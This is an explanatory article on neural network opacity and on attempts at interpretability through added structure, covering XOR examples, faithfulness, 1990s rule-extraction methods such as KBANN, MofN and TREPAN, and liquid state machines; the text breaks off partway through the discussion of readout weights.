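# The black-box criticism of neural networks and the attempt to make them interpretable by adding structure

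## Neural networks, black boxes and added structure

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through many small arithmetic steps. It learns from examples instead of explicit instructions. Such networks recognise faces, translate text and write software. Everything a network has learned is stored in a long list of numbers called weights, but people cannot tell what the network has learned by reading them. In 1990 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called this the Problem of Opacity. Some researchers leave the network as it is and explain its behaviour afterwards. Others change how it is built, hoping that added structure will make its workings easier to follow.

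### Units, weights and training

The basic element of a network is the unit. It takes in numbers from the input or from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through an activation function to produce its output. The simplest activation function is a threshold, which gives 1 if the total exceeds some value and 0 otherwise. Units are usually arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and the layers in between are called hidden because neither the data nor the desired answer specifies what values their units should take.

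The topology of a network is its set of units and the pattern of connections among them. In a feedforward network, signals travel only from input to output. A recurrent network has loops, so a unit's output depends partly on earlier outputs, and the network's state retains some information about recent inputs.

Training a network means finding good weights, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, showed how to do this efficiently in networks with hidden units. They measured the error as E = ½ Σ (t − o)², where t is the target for an output unit and o is its actual output. Each weight w changes by −η ∂E/∂w, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

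The main task is to find the derivative, which takes two passes. A forward pass computes all the outputs, and a backward pass then computes an error signal δ for every unit. With the smooth, S-shaped activation function they used, an output unit has δ = (t − o)·o(1 − o), where t is the target and o is the unit's output. For a hidden unit, δ is its own o(1 − o) times the sum of the δs of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. Each weight changes in proportion to the δ at its receiving end times the output at its sending end. A hard threshold would not work here because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form today, computes the adjustment on samples of the data.

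Gradient descent reduces the output error E. E does not depend on what the hidden units mean, so any internal arrangement with a low error is acceptable.

### One function, two internal organisations

For example, a single threshold unit cannot compute the exclusive-or function (XOR), which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so its threshold θ is at least 0. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so each of its two weights exceeds θ. But then the sum of the weights exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1, although XOR gives 0 there.

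Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR. Each receives both inputs with a weight of 1. One has a threshold of 0.5 and computes OR, so it comes on when at least one input is on. The other has a threshold of 1.5 and computes AND, so it comes on only when both are. The output is y = OR − AND, which a person can put into words as "one or the other, and not both". This is the two-input case of a pattern that Rumelhart and colleagues drew for deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In that pattern, the hidden units count the ones and connect to the output with alternating signs.

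Two different hidden units, g1 = 2·OR − AND and g2 = OR − 2·AND, can replace the original ones without changing the output. Their sum is 3·OR − 3·AND, so y = (g1 + g2)/3 is again OR − AND.

| Inputs | OR | AND | OR − AND | g1 | g2 | (g1 + g2)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

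The two networks give the same output for every input. But g1 is 0 when there are no ones, 2 when there is a single one and 1 when there are two, a pattern that matches no concept we have a name for. The same is true of g2. (A threshold unit could not compute g1 directly from the inputs, because its output never falls as the total rises. A unit whose activation function rises and then falls could.) Knowing everything about how a network behaves is therefore not enough to determine how it is organised inside.

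A trained network can also have the same wiring and give the same answers as a hand-designed one while its hidden unit computes something different. Rumelhart and colleagues designed an XOR network by hand with direct connections from the inputs to the output and one hidden unit, which computed AND. They then trained a network with the same wiring. After 558 passes through the four input patterns, its hidden unit came on when neither input was on, and switched the output off.

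In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much the hidden code can vary without changing the output in networks whose units only multiply and add. Suppose a matrix W1 turns the input into the hidden code and W2 turns the hidden code into the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same, because the two changes cancel. (The step from OR and AND to g1 and g2 is one such Q.) In a network that places items in a hierarchy, they could even choose hidden codes that form the shape of an elephant when plotted, and the network still solved the task perfectly.

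However, Braun and colleagues found that for a network to keep working when noise disturbs its weights, the similarities between its hidden activity patterns must reflect the task, whereas robustness to input noise and good generalisation do not require this. Their simulations suggest that this also holds for nonlinear networks. Even so, task-related similarities between whole patterns do not give single units a meaning, because rotating the patterns preserves the similarities but changes what each unit responds to. Actual networks can also behave identically while differing inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same image with very different internal representations.

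### Why a network is a black box although nothing is hidden

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot follow. The term covers two situations, as Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, pointed out: the function may be too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or a company may be keeping it secret. Publishing the weights cures only the secrecy. Anyone who has them can record every unit, switch units off and repeat any calculation, and still be unable to say what the network has learned. That remaining property is opacity. (Researchers also apply the word to methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, uses "black-box" for monitoring that reads a model's outputs and written reasoning, and "white-box" for monitoring that inspects its internal activity.)

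Much of the opacity comes from the way networks store things. In the recoded XOR network, OR can still be recovered as (2·g1 − g2)/3 and AND as (g1 − 2·g2)/3, so both units help to represent both concepts. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, described this kind of storage on a larger scale and contrasted it with a local representation, which gives every concept its own unit. They granted that local representations are easier to understand, but distributed ones generalise automatically. If chimpanzees and gorillas correspond to similar patterns over the same units, then a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions adjusts connections that the gorilla pattern also uses, which changes its estimate for gorillas too. But because every connection helps to store many patterns, nobody can point to the place where one item is kept. Hinton and colleagues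 also warned that when a network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interactions, people who wire it by hand may feel they understand it, but that feeling "can often be illusory".

Researchers now disagree about how opaque today's large networks are. In late 2025 the AI company Anthropic still stated on the home page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it publishes research on the insides of models, that "nobody really knows how they work internally", referring to large language models. A year later Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers can now understand most single neurons (the hidden units) even in very large models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, made the technical case that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

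Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, came to a similar view by looking at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron they studied contributes "John" in response to both a question about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel, which explains why it responds to two seemingly unrelated questions. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

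A network can still be hard to follow as a whole even when its parts are readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, so a person who wants to follow one prediction has more to read in the largest model.

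### Explaining afterwards, or building to be read

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a network's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. It may be a heat map over the input, a written justification, or a simpler model that imitates the original. A system that is interpretable by design needs no separate explanation, because a person can read the parts that produce its output.

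In either case, the explanation needs to be faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that produced the output. Explaining the recoded XOR network as "OR minus AND" correctly predicts every output but describes two units the network does not have. Rudin gives the higher-stakes example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history, and do not use race explicitly. Since both correlate with race in the data, an explanatory model could match the original's predictions well but wrongly give "because they are black" as the reason for a prediction. Rudin argues more generally that a post-hoc model can never be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original and nobody would need the original.

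Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but they would learn nothing true from the highlights about how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg also found that many tests of faithfulness rest on an unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two XOR networks are a counterexample to this assumption.

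Jacovi and Goldberg are also sceptical of claims that a model is "inherently interpretable". They think such claims should be verified by the same standards as any post-hoc method, and recall that researchers once made this claim about attention weights (the numbers a language model uses to weigh parts of its input) before later work cast doubt on it. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and want faithfulness judged by degree instead.

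Measuring those degrees remains an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available measures rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns a method for describing a model's internal activity in words, requires at minimum that a check be able to refute the explanation. One such check is to derive predictions from the explanation, intervene in the model and see whether the predictions come true.

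### Where structure can go, and how to tell whether it helps

A designer can constrain which connections exist, which parts training may change, or what certain named units stand for. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) shapes the connections by evolving a network's topology and weights together, starting from minimal networks. A liquid state machine restricts training to a simple readout, which turns the state of a fixed recurrent circuit of spiking neurons into an output. A neuro-symbolic system assigns meanings by combining a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. NEAT and liquid state machines were not invented to make networks interpretable, though other people later hoped they would.

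The XOR example gives some reason for caution about adding structure. The network's topology alone did not determine whether its single hidden unit meant "both" or "neither". Restricting training is easy, since gradient descent works just as well when some weights stay fixed, as Rumelhart and colleagues remarked. But if the hidden units are fixed as g1 and g2 and only the output weights are trained, the result is a simple readout, with two weights of 1/3, on top of two units whose meaning nobody can name. Labeling a unit "AND" does not make it compute AND. Familiar formats do not guarantee interpretability either. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

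It is more useful to ask whether a person can trace the finished system's outputs to their causes. Lipton's strict version requires that someone can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Without the time limit, every network would meet this standard. The steps also have to mean something, as they do in the OR and AND network, where two ones give 0 because the AND unit cancels the OR unit.

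Experiments can test whether people can predict the effect of a change. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that asked people for the output of a formula, and for how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. The change can also be to the system itself. Removing the AND unit leaves plain OR, which is easy to guess. If g2 is removed instead, the output becomes 0, 2/3 or 1/3 for zero, one or two ones, which people can find only by calculating it.

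Lipton asked whether people can correct a fault by editing a part of the model, in connection with European rules on algorithmic decisions. If people are to contest a decision, an explanation has to offer a way of changing it when its grounds prove false. If the XOR network should have computed OR, the readable version can be fixed by setting the weight from the AND unit to 0. In the recoded version, both output weights have to change together, from 1/3 and 1/3 to 2/3 and −1/3, and nothing about either unit suggests those values. This is a minor nuisance with two units, but Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get even a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

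## The complaint about opacity and its first remedies, 1990 to 1999

By 1990 AI researchers had split into two camps. Symbolic researchers wrote knowledge down as explicit facts and rules, while connectionists trained neural networks. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) thought both camps were wrong to look for a single best method, and described the weaknesses of each approach. He considered opacity the most serious weakness of neural networks.

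### Minsky's Problem of Opacity

Minsky's complaint was that the knowledge held in a network's numerical coefficients "is not accessible outside that net". He was thinking mainly of access by other parts of the same machine, though the problem also applies to people. In his theory, a mind consists of many small specialised parts, called agencies, that use one another. If one agency has learned to recognise chairs, another that plans a route through a room can use its results but cannot access what it has learned about chairs.

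Distributed representations make this worse, because another system has no single place to look. Minsky thought they would eventually limit learning too. After a success or failure, a system has to work out which piece of its knowledge was responsible and then try a variation on it, which is hard when the knowledge has no separate pieces. He therefore expected large uniform networks to stall on harder problems unless something pushed them to form distinct sub-concepts, though he allowed that the stall might come only at sizes "quite large enough for our purposes". His caveat has held up better than his prediction, since gradient descent assigns credit to every weight without needing separate pieces, and networks with many billions of weights have kept improving, though they are still opaque.

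Minsky's remedy was to combine neural networks with symbolic programs. Networks are good at judging similarity and adding up weak evidence, and symbolic programs are good at searching alternatives and keeping track of intermediate results. He imagined many small networks, densely connected inside but sparsely connected to one another, with supervising parts that work from summaries of what the others do. The essay contains no algorithm for building such a system.

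Minsky suspected that brains work around the opacity problem without solving it. He thought some parts of the brain observe other parts from outside and form rough models of them, "as though they were like miniature scientists". Such a model can be useful even if it is wrong, whereas an exact one would only duplicate the original. This is close to what people now call post-hoc explanation, whose main weakness is also that it can be wrong about the system it explains.

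He conceded that opaque methods are sometimes acceptable, since people also decide by adding up evidence and often have no time to analyse it. He also conceded that symbolic systems can be opaque. His example was the logical formula "A and B, or A and C, or A and D, or B and C, or B and D, or C and D". It is true whenever at least two of the four statements are true, but none of its six terms expresses that idea. Rewriting the formula as a count makes the idea visible. In his view, both extremes lose the concepts of intermediate size that people reason with.

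Two years earlier, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* had made a different complaint about networks as models of the mind. They argued that thoughts have parts that recombine, so anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Classical symbol systems get this ability from the structure of their expressions. They said connectionist models have no such structure, and networks could at most be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs. Their objection applies even to perfectly readable networks, such as one they discuss that models how people see an ambiguous drawing of a cube and has a label on every node.

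### What users could not do with a trained network

During the 1990s the complaint became more practical. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) called a trained network essentially a "black box" and compared it to Fermat's remark about his last theorem, which announced a wonderful discovery without revealing it. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994), a survey of the field, described networks' inability to explain their decisions as a main drawback for practical use.

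Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* gave two reasons for wanting to understand a trained network. Users wanted to check it before relying on it, and they wanted to learn from it, because a network trained on scientific data may have picked up relationships that nobody had noticed. According to the paper, users did not simply switch to a more readable method, such as a decision tree (a flowchart of tests that a program learns from examples), because networks made fewer errors on many problems where people wanted to understand the result.

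Researchers had already interpreted some small networks by eye. Baron describes one that Rumelhart and colleagues trained on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. One hidden unit encoded a person's nationality, another the generation and another the branch of the family. In a network that learned to open the bidding in bridge, some hidden units responded to the number of cards in each suit. But each interpretation required a person who knew the subject, and none provided a procedure that would work on other networks.

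Rule extraction was meant to describe a network in if-then rules. For each unit, a program can search for sets of inputs that guarantee the unit comes on, whatever the other inputs are, and turn each set into a rule. But the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features. Craven and Shavlik's *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* points out that each yes-or-no feature can appear in a rule as true, as false or not at all, so n features allow 3ⁿ rules. Twenty features allow about 3.5 billion. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano limited rules to four conditions but still extracted more than 400 for one of their network's 23 outputs, according to Towell and Shavlik.

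### Putting rules in

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, made the search easier by starting from a network that was already readable. Their system, KBANN, turns a set of rules into a network and then trains it on examples. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* describes it in full. Its main purpose was accuracy, since experts often have rules that are roughly right and examples can correct them.

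Take the rule "A if B and C and not D". KBANN creates a unit for A and connects it to B, C and D. Conditions that must be true get a weight of 4, and conditions that must be false get −4. (Towell and Shavlik found by trial that 4 works well.) The threshold is (P − ½) × 4, where P is the number of conditions that must be true. Here P is 2, so the threshold is 6, which is the same as adding a bias of −6 to the sum:

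total = 4B + 4C − 4D − 6

If B and C are true and D is false, the total is 2. Otherwise it is −2 or less. For example, it is −2 when only B is true or when all three are true. The S-shaped activation function turns 2 into an output of 0.88 and −2 into 0.12, so the unit is on when the rule applies and off when it does not.

When several rules lead to the same conclusion, each gets its own hidden unit, and the conclusion turns on if any of those units is on. If all the conditions were connected directly to the conclusion, half the conditions of one rule and half those of another could together turn it on even though neither rule was satisfied. Experts' rules usually have intermediate conclusions, which also become hidden units. Most of the hidden units therefore start out with a name and a known meaning.

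KBANN then adds links with near-zero weights from inputs that the rules do not mention, so that training can introduce conditions the experts missed. It trains the resulting network by ordinary gradient descent.

### How training blurs a rule, and how to get one back

Nothing in gradient descent keeps the weights at 4 and −4. Suppose that in the training examples another input, E, matters as much as B and C. After training, the weights might be 4.1 for B, 4.0 for C, 3.9 for E and −4.0 for D, with 0.2 and 0.1 for two further inputs, F and G, and a bias of −6.1. A reader can no longer see the original rule in these numbers.

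Towell and Shavlik designed a method called MofN to recover a rule from such a unit. The name refers to conditions of the form "at least M of these N statements are true". The method works in six steps, which would treat this unit as follows:

1. It groups links with similar weights: B, C and E; D by itself; F and G.
2. It replaces each weight with the average of its group, giving 4.0, −4.0 and 0.15.
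3. It removes groups that make no difference. F and G together add at most 0.3. The other inputs can only add up to −4, 0, 4, 8 or 12, so 0.3 never carries the sum across the threshold of 6.1.
4. It retrains the biases with the weights fixed, in case the earlier steps have shifted the point at which a unit comes on. Here this changes little.
5. It writes the unit as a rule: A if 4 × (the number of B, C and E that are true) − 4 × (1 if D is true) is more than 6.1.
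6. It simplifies the rule where it can.

The unit now computes "A if at least three of these four hold: B, C, E, not D". The expert's rule is still one of the four ways to meet this condition, and the other three come from the examples. A search for plain if-then rules would list all four separately and leave the reader to notice the pattern, as in Minsky's formula.

MofN assumes that units are almost fully on or fully off. It also assumes that they keep roughly the meanings they had before training, because the extracted rules reuse the experts' names for them. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable in their trained networks. However, they warned that when the experts' vocabulary lacks a concept the network needs, training changes an existing unit to represent it. The extracted rule then uses the unit's old name even though the unit's meaning has changed.

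### The promoter experiment

The main test, taken from molecular biology, was to decide whether a sequence of 57 DNA letters contained a promoter, the short stretch just before a gene where the enzyme that reads the gene attaches. Of the 106 examples, 53 did. The starting rules came from the biological literature and required exact matches with typical promoter sequences. Real promoters rarely match exactly, so before training the rules recognised none of the 53.

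The rules were still a useful starting point. Towell and Shavlik report that after training on 80 examples, KBANN networks misclassified 7.5% of new sequences, compared with 14.2% for FOCL, a system that revises the rules directly in symbolic form. With about 15 training examples, KBANN came within five percentage points of its final error rate, while ordinary networks needed more than 50 to get that close to theirs. KBANN's advantage over ordinary networks shrank with more data. On a second DNA problem, with thousands of examples, ordinary networks ended up about two percentage points ahead.

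In one control experiment, Towell and Shavlik kept the wiring that the rules had produced but replaced the weights with random ones. These networks learned more slowly than KBANN networks and made more errors on new sequences, doing no better than ordinary networks. In this case the wiring helped only together with the weights that gave its units a meaning.

Bad rules can also do harm. In one artificial problem, Towell and Shavlik corrupted a correct rule in 15 ways, and in seven of those cases the network got stuck near the wrong rule and could not learn even its training examples.

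They then extracted rules from the trained promoter networks with MofN and, for comparison, with a search for plain if-then rules they called SUBSET. SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. MofN produced nine rules from one network with about 3,000 links. The MofN rules gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the training examples, compared with 87% for the SUBSET rules. On new sequences, the accuracy of the MofN rules was not significantly different from the network's.

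The starting rules had also required a particular "conformation", a pattern of letters thought to affect the twist of the DNA. The trained network ignored this pattern and the extracted rules left it out, a result of interest to biologists. A purely symbolic system dropped the same requirement, so the omission was probably not a quirk of the network.

These are good results, but the nine rules are harder to read than their small number suggests. Several are weighted sums, such as 3.8 times the number of matches with one pattern plus 3.0 times the matches with a second, minus 3.0 times the matches with a third. Towell and Shavlik called the rules "somewhat murky" and were not fully satisfied with them. The overall agreement figures also obscure how poorly the rules reproduce the network's mistakes. On the second DNA problem, the rules agreed with the network in 95% of the cases where it was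 right but only 31% of those where it was wrong, so they often cannot show a user why the network made a mistake.

### Proving rules about a whole network

MofN needs a network that was initialized from rules, and most networks are not. In an ordinary network the hidden units have no assigned meanings, so translating them one by one gives rules about things nobody can identify. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun avoided this by looking for rules that connect the network's inputs directly to its outputs, and he proved that each rule holds.

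His method, validity interval analysis, gives every unit a range that its output must stay within. To prove a rule, it assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. If the original unit for A can take any inputs from 0 to 1, a proposed rule might be that A is on (its output is above 0.5) whenever B and C are at least 0.8 and D is at most 0.05. The opposite assumption is that the output is 0.5 or less somewhere in this region, which requires 4B + 4C − 4D to be at most 6.

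The forward phase works from the inputs to the output. In this region the sum is at least 3.2 + 3.2 − 0.2 = 6.2. That is more than 6, so the assumption is false and the rule is proved. The backward phase works from the output to the inputs. If the sum is at most 6, with C at least 0.8 and D at most 0.05, then B is at most 0.75, which contradicts the requirement that B be at least 0.8.

For this unit either phase is enough. In a network with several layers, the method goes back and forth, using linear programming (a technique for finding the largest and smallest values that a set of linear constraints allows) to tighten one range after another. The ranges can only shrink. If no possible values remain, the rule holds for every input in the region, including untested ones. If some remain, the rule may still be true, because the method handles each layer of weights separately, which makes its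 bounds cautious.

To find rules worth proving, Thrun started from a single example and widened the ranges of its inputs step by step for as long as the rule could be proved. He tried this on a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints, to find which joint positions were safe and which would drive the arm into the table. One surprisingly simple rule was that a position is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° and the third's is at most 27.3°, whatever the angles of the other three joints. This rule covered 17.1% of all possible positions.

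Most rules covered far less. According to Thrun's table, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the space, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6% and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. (He also writes that 11 rules covered more than half, which does not fit these figures.) The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, but each rule describes a box with flat sides. The boxes therefore have to get smaller and smaller near the boundary, and no finite number of them fills the space, even for this network with only five hidden units.

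### Asking the network questions

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, feeds inputs to a network, records the outputs and grows a decision tree that approximates them, without using the network's weights. The tree is a concise description of the network's behavior, but it is not proven to match the network.

An ordinary program for learning trees runs short of data as it goes, because each branch divides the examples into smaller groups. TREPAN can always get more by making up inputs and letting the network label them. It proceeds as follows:

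1. The network labels all the training examples, and these labels replace the original ones.
2. TREPAN picks the unfinished branch where the tree stands to gain most. It multiplies the share of inputs that reach the branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. It generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests leading to that branch, until it has at least 1,000 cases including the training examples there.
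4. It chooses the single test that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by building an "at least M of N" test around it.
5. It closes a branch when the network almost certainly gives the same answer to everything that reaches it. The whole process stops when no branches are left or the tree has 15 tests.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from the data, on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in a larger data set, finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. Accuracy is the percentage of new cases classified correctly, and fidelity is the percentage on which the tree agrees with the network.

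| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

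TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, though for promoters the difference was not statistically significant. A user who wanted a readable tree therefore got a more accurate one by training a network first and imitating it than by learning a tree directly from the data. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* reports that the method also worked on noisy financial data, where a TREPAN tree predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark as accurately as the network it came from.

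The trees are less convincing as explanations of the network. For promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on about one sequence in seven. Even a tree with perfect fidelity would describe only what the network does, not how, since the readable XOR network and the recoded one would produce the same tree. TREPAN works like one of Minsky's miniature scientists, but it can run unlimited experiments on the network.

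It is also uncertain how much easier the trees were to understand. Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and counted tests and symbols instead. TREPAN's trees had fewer tests on every problem. But "at least M of N" tests are longer, and on the promoter problem its trees averaged 23.8 symbols, against 11.2 for C4.5. Towell and Shavlik counted rules and conditions, and themselves judged the meaning of individual rules. Neither team tested whether other people could use the rules or trees to predict what a network would do.

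### Why the methods scaled badly

Rule extraction worked on networks with a few dozen hidden units or fewer. It produced descriptions that specialists could read and that were often nearly as accurate as the network. Occasionally the descriptions contained a discovery. Larger networks caused different problems for different methods.

Searching unit by unit becomes impractical because the number of possible conditions doubles with every link to a unit. MofN avoids this by treating similar links as a group, but it needs roughly correct rules for the task to start from, and nobody can write those for recognising a face or a spoken word. Small errors in translating each unit can also add up from layer to layer. Thrun's proofs avoid this build-up of errors, but they require many rounds of linear programming, and the robot arm example shows how long an exact description can be even for a tiny network.

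TREPAN runs on networks of any size, and its trees stay small because the user limits their size, but this reduces their fidelity to the network. Craven and Shavlik acknowledged that in some domains only a very large tree would match the network closely. Minsky had noted that a perfect model of a network would merely repeat it, and Thrun came to a similar conclusion after building one of the most exact methods of the decade. He wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

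All these methods also relied on inputs that already meant something to people. A rule that tests a joint angle, a vote or a letter of DNA is readable because a person chose and named that feature before the network was trained. The deep networks that revived the complaint after 2012 learned from raw pixels, and a rule about the brightness of three pixels explains very little, even if it is short and provably correct.

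## Liquid state machines and the small liquid networks that followed, from 2002

The liquid state machine came out of neuroscience. In *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States* (2002), Maass, Natschläger and Markram set out to explain how the cortex handles a fast-changing stream of input with recurrent circuits that look much the same everywhere. They left the recurrent circuit as it was and trained only a simple layer that reads its activity. In most liquid state machines, inspecting this layer reveals very little, even though it is simple.

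### A model of the cortex

Up to 80% of the synapses (connections between neurons) in a column of cortex belong to recurrent loops. Maass and colleagues thought existing theories handled these loops poorly. Models based on digital computers needed a central clock and a circuit designed for each task. Attractor networks, which compute by settling into stable states, needed time to settle and a very large number of states (1,024 to store ten bits).

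They compared the cortex to a pool of water instead. A pool can act as a memory even though its only stable state is a flat surface. After someone throws pebbles into it, the ripples keep moving, but at any moment they depend on which pebbles landed and when. Anything that can interpret the ripples can therefore recover some of that history.

They noted that a human observer of such a circuit would look for distinct features that remain stable over time. They instead treated the circuit as input to a readout neuron, which receives signals from hundreds or thousands of other neurons at once and can learn to work without such features. Their model therefore works even if the circuit contains nothing a person would recognise.

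### The liquid and the readout

The liquid turns the history of the input u into a state x, and the readout f turns the current state into the output y:

x(t) = (Lu)(t)

y(t) = f(x(t))

L is a filter, meaning it maps one whole function of time to another. The readout has no memory, so any information it uses about the past must be in x(t).

In the 2002 model, the liquid is a circuit of spiking neurons. Each neuron adds up the current it receives, gradually leaks it away, and sends a brief pulse, or spike, when the total reaches a threshold. Because spikes are so brief, the state consists of smoothed traces, one per neuron. Each trace jumps when its neuron spikes and then decays with a time constant of 30 milliseconds.

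Two decaying traces can show the principle without spiking neurons. At each step, each trace multiplies its old value by a fixed decay factor and adds the new input. In this example, the factors are 0.5 and 0.9, and the readout receives the values of both traces at step 4.

| Input | Trace with decay 0.5 | Trace with decay 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One pulse at step 1 | 0.125 | 0.729 |
| One pulse at step 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

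A readout that checks whether the first trace is above 0.3 can tell the late pulse from the early one. A person can follow this machine completely because each trace has a plain meaning. The first is large only if a pulse arrived recently, and the second fades more slowly.

If every input is 0 or 1, the first trace works like a binary number. A pulse at step 3 adds 0.5, one at step 2 adds 0.25 and one at step 1 adds 0.125, so a value of 0.625 can only mean pulses at steps 1 and 3. But with an error of 0.1 in the trace, we often couldn't tell whether there was a pulse at step 1, and older pulses add even less. The filter that produces this trace has fading memory, which means that for any precision we want in its present output, it is enough to know the input approximately over some finite stretch of the past.

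### What the universality theorem guarantees

Maass and colleagues proved that liquid state machines can approximate a very wide range of computations if two conditions hold. The separation property requires that, for any two input histories that differ at some point, at least one of the simple filters available for building the liquid responds to them differently. The approximation property requires that the readouts can approximate any continuous function of the liquid's state as closely as desired.

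The theorem applies to any filter F that has fading memory and is time-invariant (delaying the input delays the output by the same amount and changes nothing else). For any error ε > 0, there is a finite set of the simple filters and a readout that together produce an output within ε of F's output at all times, for every input that stays within fixed bounds and does not change too fast. The proof uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which gives conditions under which combinations of simple functions can approximate all continuous ones.

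The conditions are easy to meet. Decaying traces like the two above have the separation property if every decay rate is available, and so do delays, which only repeat the input a little later. A random recurrent circuit can provide enough variety, but the theorem does not require one.

Conversely, if the readouts are continuous, these machines can approximate only time-invariant filters with fading memory. They cannot compute whether a pulse has ever occurred, or whether the number of pulses so far is odd, because either answer may depend on a pulse in the distant past.

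"Universal" here means that a suitable set of filters exists for each task and each level of precision. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular circuit of 135 neurons will do. *Universality conditions of unified classical and quantum reservoir computing* (Monzani and Prati, 2024) makes this explicit by defining universality as a property of a whole family of machines. Its conditions include that the sum or product of any two input-output mappings in the family also belongs to the family, which no single circuit can satisfy. The theorem also doesn't establish how many examples training needs or whether anyone can understand the result.

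### What random circuits could do

Maass and colleagues simulated 135 spiking neurons connected at random, with nearby neurons more likely to be connected. One test used five patterns, each made of 40 parallel spike trains lasting half a second. Five groups of readout neurons each learned to respond to one of the patterns after training on 20 noisy versions of each pattern. They also recognised new noisy versions, usually as soon as enough of the input had arrived.

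Another test measured memory. The input was a one-second spike train made of four segments, each a slightly jittered copy of one of two random templates. At the end of the second, four linear readouts had to identify the template used for each segment. They partly succeeded even for segments that had ended several hundred milliseconds earlier, although a neuron's own trace decays in about 30 milliseconds. The information survived in activity circulating in the circuit and in synapses whose strength depends on recent use. When the researchers replaced these synapses with ones of constant strength, accuracy dropped considerably for every segment but the last.

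The amount of wiring also mattered. A circuit without recurrent connections lost information about past inputs too quickly, while one with too many long connections became nearly chaotic, so that small jitters in the input changed its state as much as a different pattern did. Between these extremes, six readouts attached to the same circuit could learn to perform six unrelated tasks at once, such as tracking the total firing rate and counting coincidences between two inputs.

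Training was simple because a linear readout's squared error has only one minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local one.

### Why the readout weights explain so little

The two traces were readable because each had a known decay rate and nothing else affected it. In a random circuit, a neuron's activity mixes many traces. For example, a readout might receive input from only three neurons that mix the two traces, x₁ and x₂.

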